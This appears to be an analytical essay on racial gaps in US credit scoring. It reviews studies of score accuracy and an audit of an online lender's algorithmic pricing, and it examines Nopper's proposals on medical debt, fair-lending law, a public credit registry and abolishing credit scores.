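To look for errors in the scores, the researchers compared people with the same score. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white people. The score therefore underestimated the risk of delinquency for Black borrowers as a group. The researchers then looked at people who had no such delinquency over the four years. Among them, Black people had received scores 71 points lower on average than white people.

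Both results can be true at once. Suppose a lender gives everyone either a high or a low grade, and 10 percent of people with high grades and 60 percent of people with low grades default. In group A, 80 people have high grades and 20 have low ones. Eighty people repay, including 8 with low grades. In group B, 30 people have high grades and 70 have low ones. Fifty-five people repay, including 28 with low grades. A low grade means the same risk of default in both groups, but one in ten of the people who repay in group A have low grades, compared with about half in group B.

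No scoring formula can avoid this while the groups default at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Credit scores don't exaggerate the risk of lending to Black people as a group, but they do underrate Black borrowers who always pay. Bakker and colleagues found that even among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, Black people's scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower. The difference must come from other things in the file, such as balances or the age of accounts.

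### Prices at online lenders

An audit also found that a large online lending platform underestimated Black borrowers' risk when it set prices. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 that software alone had approved and priced. They used a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If a lender's interest rates match each borrower's risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If the lender overcharges one group, loans to that group should earn more.

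Loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender had not planned this gap, since its target returns for Black borrowers were among the highest. The gap remained when the researchers estimated what would happen if everyone accepted the first loan they asked for, so it was not due to Black borrowers being better at turning down expensive offers.

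The best explanation is that the model predicted too few defaults among Black borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same data, and the substitute made this error. They also found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate, which suggests that the real model made the same error.

This is good evidence that the platform didn't overcharge the Black borrowers it accepted. But the audit compares returns only on loans the platform made, so we can't tell from it whether the platform turned away many reliable Black applicants. The researchers also had to infer race from names and addresses. And the platform combined ordinary credit data with non-traditional information, so we can't tell from the overall result whether data on, say, education would help or hurt Black applicants.

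Research on mortgages gives a less favourable picture. Before co-writing the audit, Robert Bartlett worked with Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace on *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). They studied mortgages backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so they have less reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at others.

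Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo (2021) disputed this kind of result in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* They also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in "discount points" (upfront fees that buy a lower rate) offset those gaps. If that is right, many minority borrowers were paying less at the start and more later, and comparing interest rates alone exaggerates the difference in price.

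The mortgage results would not contradict the audit even if Bartlett and colleagues were entirely right. A lender can predict risk well and still charge some people more because they have fewer other offers, or predict it badly in a way that happens to favour them.

### Accurate scores and unequal conditions

Nopper's argument depends mostly on unequal conditions. If Black households pay late more often because they have less money, as Nopper argues, a model that counts those late payments may be accurate. The audit therefore doesn't refute Nopper, though it does count against critics who assume that an algorithm must be overestimating Black borrowers' risk.

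But the evidence on why people pay late complicates Nopper's account. Bakker and colleagues used more than a decade of income data and found that differences in income explained only 30 percent of the racial gap in repayment. Adding several measures of wealth did not reduce the gap any further. They also cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquency. These findings suggest that wages and savings are not the main reason people pay late.

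By age 25, over 69 percent of Black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31 percent of white people. Most of these debts were credit cards, student loans, and medical, phone or utility bills that had gone to collectors. The researchers found that where people grew up had a large effect on whether they repaid, even among people who later earned the same income. They found the most support for explanations involving social networks, including whether someone has family or friends who can lend them money in an emergency.

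Unequal childhoods and family help still count as unequal conditions, so Nopper's broader claim holds. But the simpler version, that people pay late because they earn too little that month, explains less than Nopper suggests.

These findings also suggest that more accurate scores may not narrow the racial gap, as people on the other side often assume. Bakker and colleagues conclude that more accurate scores could widen the gap, because current scores understate the racial difference in default rates. They cite research on mortgages in which adding account information widened it. Coots and colleagues ran a cruder test by adding race to their model, which a lender could not legally do. The model's predictions improved, but approvals of Black applicants fell by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. New data on rent or bills could therefore help a Black tenant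 who has paid on time for years and still lower the average score of Black borrowers.

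## Nopper's policy proposals and what became of them

In the 2020 report, Nopper proposes taking some information out of credit files, making scoring methods public and eventually removing private companies from credit scoring. To show public support, Nopper cites an online poll of likely voters that Data for Progress ran on 24 and 25 July 2020. The table shows percentages that combine the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers.

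| Proposal | All: support | All: oppose | Black respondents: support | White respondents: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rent, utility and phone payments to credit reports | 56 | 28 | 43 | 58 |
| Add social media activity | 26 | 62 | 36 | 24 |
| Leave out medical debt | 61 | 27 | 57 | 63 |
| Publish how companies calculate scores | 68 | 19 | 50 | 71 |
| Create a public credit registry | 57 | 24 | 49 | 60 |
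| Halt negative reporting during the pandemic | 59 | 25 | 52 | 60 |
| Remove negative medical debt information during the pandemic | 65 | 20 | 52 | 68 |

Nopper gives the sample as 1,318 people in the text, but as 1,367 in the tables. The margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so the discrepancy hardly matters for the overall results.

The tables include only 184 Black respondents. Even in a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 7 points for each percentage and about 8 points for the gap between Black and white respondents. The gaps on bill data, social media data and the registry are all larger than that, but the 6-point gap on leaving out medical debt could be due to chance.

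Black respondents were less supportive than white respondents of adding bill payments, which fits Nopper's view that they have more to lose. But they were more willing to accept social media data, which Nopper also distrusts. Data for Progress didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but age may explain part of the second result, since people under 45 favoured social media data by 49 to 40 percent, while older people opposed it by a wide margin.

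Nopper warns lawmakers not to use the poll to justify alternative data. In both questions on the subject, respondents read that supporters "claim this will help" people with limited credit histories, but read nothing about late bills or privacy. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the question about a public registry. Respondents read that a registry would be more transparent and that for-profit companies would not run it, but nothing about its cost, its security or the idea of a government agency holding their financial records. If anything, the registry wording was more favourable, because the poll presented transparency as a fact and the benefit of bill data only as a claim. The 57 percent support for a registry is therefore no more reliable than the 56 percent support for bill data.

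### A halt to negative reporting

Nopper's most urgent proposal was to stop companies from reporting missed payments during the pandemic and for some time afterwards. People were losing jobs, homes and businesses, and the damage to their credit could outlast the emergency. Nopper cites an Urban Institute study that found the credit scores of people hit hard by Hurricane Sandy had fallen by an average of 10 points four years later.

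In March 2020, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown and congressman Brad Sherman introduced the Disaster Protection for Workers' Credit Act. Sherman's version would have stopped all negative reporting for four months and kept debts for COVID-19 treatment from affecting credit reports and scores. The credit industry responded that lenders could mark a missed payment with a natural-disaster code. Ed Mierzwinski of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, objected that the missed payment would still be in the system. Congress shelved the bill.

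The CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, gave borrowers narrower protection. If a lender agreed to let a borrower postpone or reduce payments on an account that was current, it had to keep reporting the account as current as long as the borrower kept to the agreement. A borrower who missed a payment without such an agreement got no protection. In June, 73 civil rights, labour, faith and consumer groups asked Congress to adopt the broader halt as part of the HEROES Act, a larger relief bill that the House had passed in May. The Senate never passed it.

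Lenders did not always follow even the narrower rule. In January 2025 Honda's US finance company agreed to pay $12.8 million in compensation and penalties over several alleged failures in credit reporting. These included improper reporting on customers whose payments the company had changed during the pandemic, according to Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (2026).

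The main argument against a full halt is that lenders who can't see missed payments may lend less or charge everyone more. That objection is serious for a long halt, but a four-month halt would have left lenders with years of earlier records. The CARES Act protection expired in 2023, after the national emergency ended, so Nopper's proposal is now mainly a model for future disasters.

### Medical debt

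Nopper also recommends permanently leaving medical debt out of credit reports. This would give lenders less information about borrowers, whereas alternative data gives them more. Nopper reasons that medical care is expensive and access to insurance often depends on having a job, so an unpaid hospital bill may reflect illness or unemployment more than carelessness with money.

Wu also points out in *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports* (2026) that about 15 million people have medical debt on their reports, although studies have found that it has little or no value in predicting whether someone will repay a debt. Some patients may not owe the money, because medical bills and insurance claims often contain mistakes.

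The credit bureaus agreed in 2022 to remove certain medical debts, including those under $500, according to Axios' *Court nixes leaving medical debt off credit reports* (2025). But their trade association opposes a complete ban. Its president, Dan Smith, said in a CDIA statement (2025) that lenders could have had "an inaccurate and incomplete picture" without this information. If Wu is right about the studies, knowing about these debts rarely helps a lender predict repayment, so a ban would cost lenders little, even though a large hospital bill can reduce what a person can afford to borrow.

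In January 2025, just before Donald Trump took office, the CFPB issued a rule that removed most medical debt from the reports lenders see and forbade most lenders from considering it. Two trade associations sued. The CFPB's new leaders stopped defending the rule and joined the associations in asking the court to cancel it. A federal court in Texas did so in July 2025. As Kuehn and colleagues explain, the court held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act expressly allows bureaus to report medical debts in coded form, and that the agency could not forbid what the Act allows. On that reading, a future CFPB could not bring the rule back unless Congress changed the law.

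That left it to the states to restrict medical debt on credit reports. Colorado passed the first such law in 2023, and Money later counted 15 states with restrictions. In October 2025 the CFPB reversed its earlier position and said that federal law overrides these state laws, according to KUNC's *Colorado ban on medical debt on credit reports challenged* (2025). About a week later ACA International, a debt collectors' association, sued Colorado. The two sides were still filing arguments in August 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *ACA International et al v. Fulford*.

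On 10 August 2026 a federal court in Texas blocked a state law that kept some out-of-network medical debts off credit reports. According to Orrick's *District court holds FCRA expressly preempts Texas law barring out-of-network medical debts* (2026), the court's main reason was that Congress had repealed a clause in the Fair Credit Reporting Act that would have let states pass stronger protections. The repeal came in 2003, before the clause took effect. The court did not defer to either of the CFPB's interpretations. National Law Review's *Texas Court Vacates CFPB Medical Debt Reporting Rule* points out that a federal appeals court had taken a narrower view of federal power over state laws in 2022. For now, a patient's protection depends on where they live and which court hears a challenge.

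### Open methods and fair-lending law

Nopper wants companies to publish how they calculate credit scores. They now disclose only roughly how much each type of information counts. One objection is that borrowers could exploit a published formula. For example, they might raise their scores by moving debts between cards just before applying for a loan, without becoming any more likely to repay. Nopper has a different doubt, saying in the interview with Weeks that transparency can amount to "saying the quiet part out loud", because people find out how a company scores them but the company keeps its power.

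Even a public formula would not settle whether a lender may use a score that disadvantages Black borrowers. Havard, who argues that lenders can discriminate through the prices they charge, wrote in 2011 that US law still favoured claims of intentional discrimination. But intent is very difficult to prove when a lender can tell a borrower that an expensive loan is the right one for their credit score, and the borrower can't see how the lender chose it. It therefore matters whether the law also covers unintended unequal effects.

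The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. From 1977, the regulation that implements it included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed, say, Black applicants. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal method would work as well. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this test and stated that the Act does not create liability for unequal effects. It summarises the change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The new rule took effect on 21 July.

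Suppose an online lender considers where applicants went to college and rejects many more Black applicants as a result. Suppose also that bank account data would predict defaults just as well, with a smaller racial gap. Under the old test, a court could find the lender liable for continuing to use the college data, even if it never meant to discriminate. Under the new rule, the lender would be liable only if it had chosen or used the data to favour or disadvantage a group.

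The CFPB argues that the effects test had no basis in the Act's wording. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already read similar words as covering unequal effects. Courts can decide for themselves what the Act means, as the Texas court did with the law on credit reports. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the same change in a second case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

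Mortgage lenders can still be liable for unequal effects, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such effects. That law does not reach most credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most there. Online lenders that use alternative data make many of these loans. Nopper's worry about new data therefore applies most strongly where federal protection has just become weaker.

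Federal agencies have also become less willing to act. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Private plaintiffs can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own laws. But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

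The association has a point, because a lender has to compare results by race to know whether a practice has unequal effects. But the lender can then choose whichever of two equally accurate models has less unequal effects and apply it to every applicant in the same way, without considering anyone's race in a lending decision.

However, the effects test did not fully address Nopper's concerns, because a lender could often defend a score that predicted default accurately, even if Black applicants had lower scores on average. Nopper's utility example involves accurate records of late payments, so restoring the test would help mainly where another method predicted default equally well with less unequal results.

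### A public credit registry

A public credit registry is a proposed government body that would keep credit records and compute scores by a published method. Nopper draws on a 2019 plan from Demos, which argued that for-profit bureaus have no incentive to care about racial fairness and called for different algorithms to address discrimination. Bernie Sanders also proposed a registry while running for president, as part of a plan to eliminate medical debt. In the 2022 statement to Congress, Nopper calls the registry Demos described "a powerful change" and supports the proposed National Credit Reporting Agency Act.

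Many people seem unhappy with the present system. The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, 5.8 million of them about credit or consumer reporting, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*. A complaint does not prove there was an error. A registry would not prevent every error, because it would presumably get its records from the same lenders, but it might settle disputes better because it would not depend on those lenders for income.

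Public ownership doesn't make records secure either. Weeks reminds listeners that hackers stole data on about 143 million Americans from Equifax in 2017. That's a good reason to distrust private bureaus, but a single government database would also attract hackers.

It is also unclear what an algorithm free of racial bias would do. Sanders promised one that "eliminates racial biases in credit scores". Elena Botella, whom Nopper quotes, argued in *Slate* that scores will be biased as long as the economy is. The large study of US credit records suggests that more accurate scores could even widen the racial gap. A registry could instead narrow the gap by making its scores less predictive, but lenders might then ignore them and build their own models. Congress would have to decide whether to forbid that.

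A registry would also be subject to politics. The CFPB issued its medical debt rule in January 2025. Within four months, after a change of president, it asked a court to cancel the rule. It later abandoned an interpretation of fair-lending law that had lasted almost half a century. If an agency like this ran the only credit registry, a new administration could change what counted against borrowers nationwide. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the main rules into law, though a bad formula would then be harder to correct.

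Nopper recognises that a registry could still impose a visibility penalty, and therefore calls for research into which alternative data, if any, a registry should use. The National Credit Reporting Agency Act did not become law before the 117th Congress ended in January 2023, and the United States still has no public registry that computes consumers' credit scores.

### Doing without credit scores

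Nopper ends the 2022 statement by suggesting that the country consider eliminating credit scoring. In the interview, Nopper says that a public registry is probably one of the better short-term options but should not be "the horizon". Nopper argues that even a good registry "capitulates to a vision of financialization", which means accepting a society in which people need banks and loans to get basic things.

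Nopper would prefer to reduce the need to borrow. Much of what people owe is for housing, medical care and education, so Nopper argues that these should be public goods and that the government should do more to control the cost of living. A family with free health care and cheap public housing would have fewer bills to miss and less reason to borrow. The experiment that gave people $1,000 a month had no significant effect on delinquency, which is a reason not to expect too much from higher incomes alone. But removing a bill is different from giving someone money to pay it, because the person can no longer fall behind on it.

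Public banking, which Nopper does not discuss in the interview, might also help. A government-owned bank would not need to make a profit, so it could charge less than a private lender. But with limited funds, it would still have to refuse some applicants or accept heavy losses.

The usual objection to abolishing credit scoring is that lenders would go back to using their own judgement. Nopper's account of the history of lending supports this objection. Before FICO's score became standard, loan officers discriminated against Black applicants, and so did banks that relied on redlining maps or their own internal systems. Weeks describes lending in that period as based on "vibes". Lenders could limit discretion with a fixed rule, such as a minimum income, but a rule that sorts applicants by their finances is already a simple credit score.

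Weeks ends the episode by saying he would love a realistic way to assess whether people can repay that considers the history of Black people and debt, but he thinks this is probably impossible. Like Nopper, he would rather give people what they need so that they borrow less. That would make credit scores matter less, but some people would still want loans to buy a car or start a business. Nopper does not explain how lenders should choose among them.
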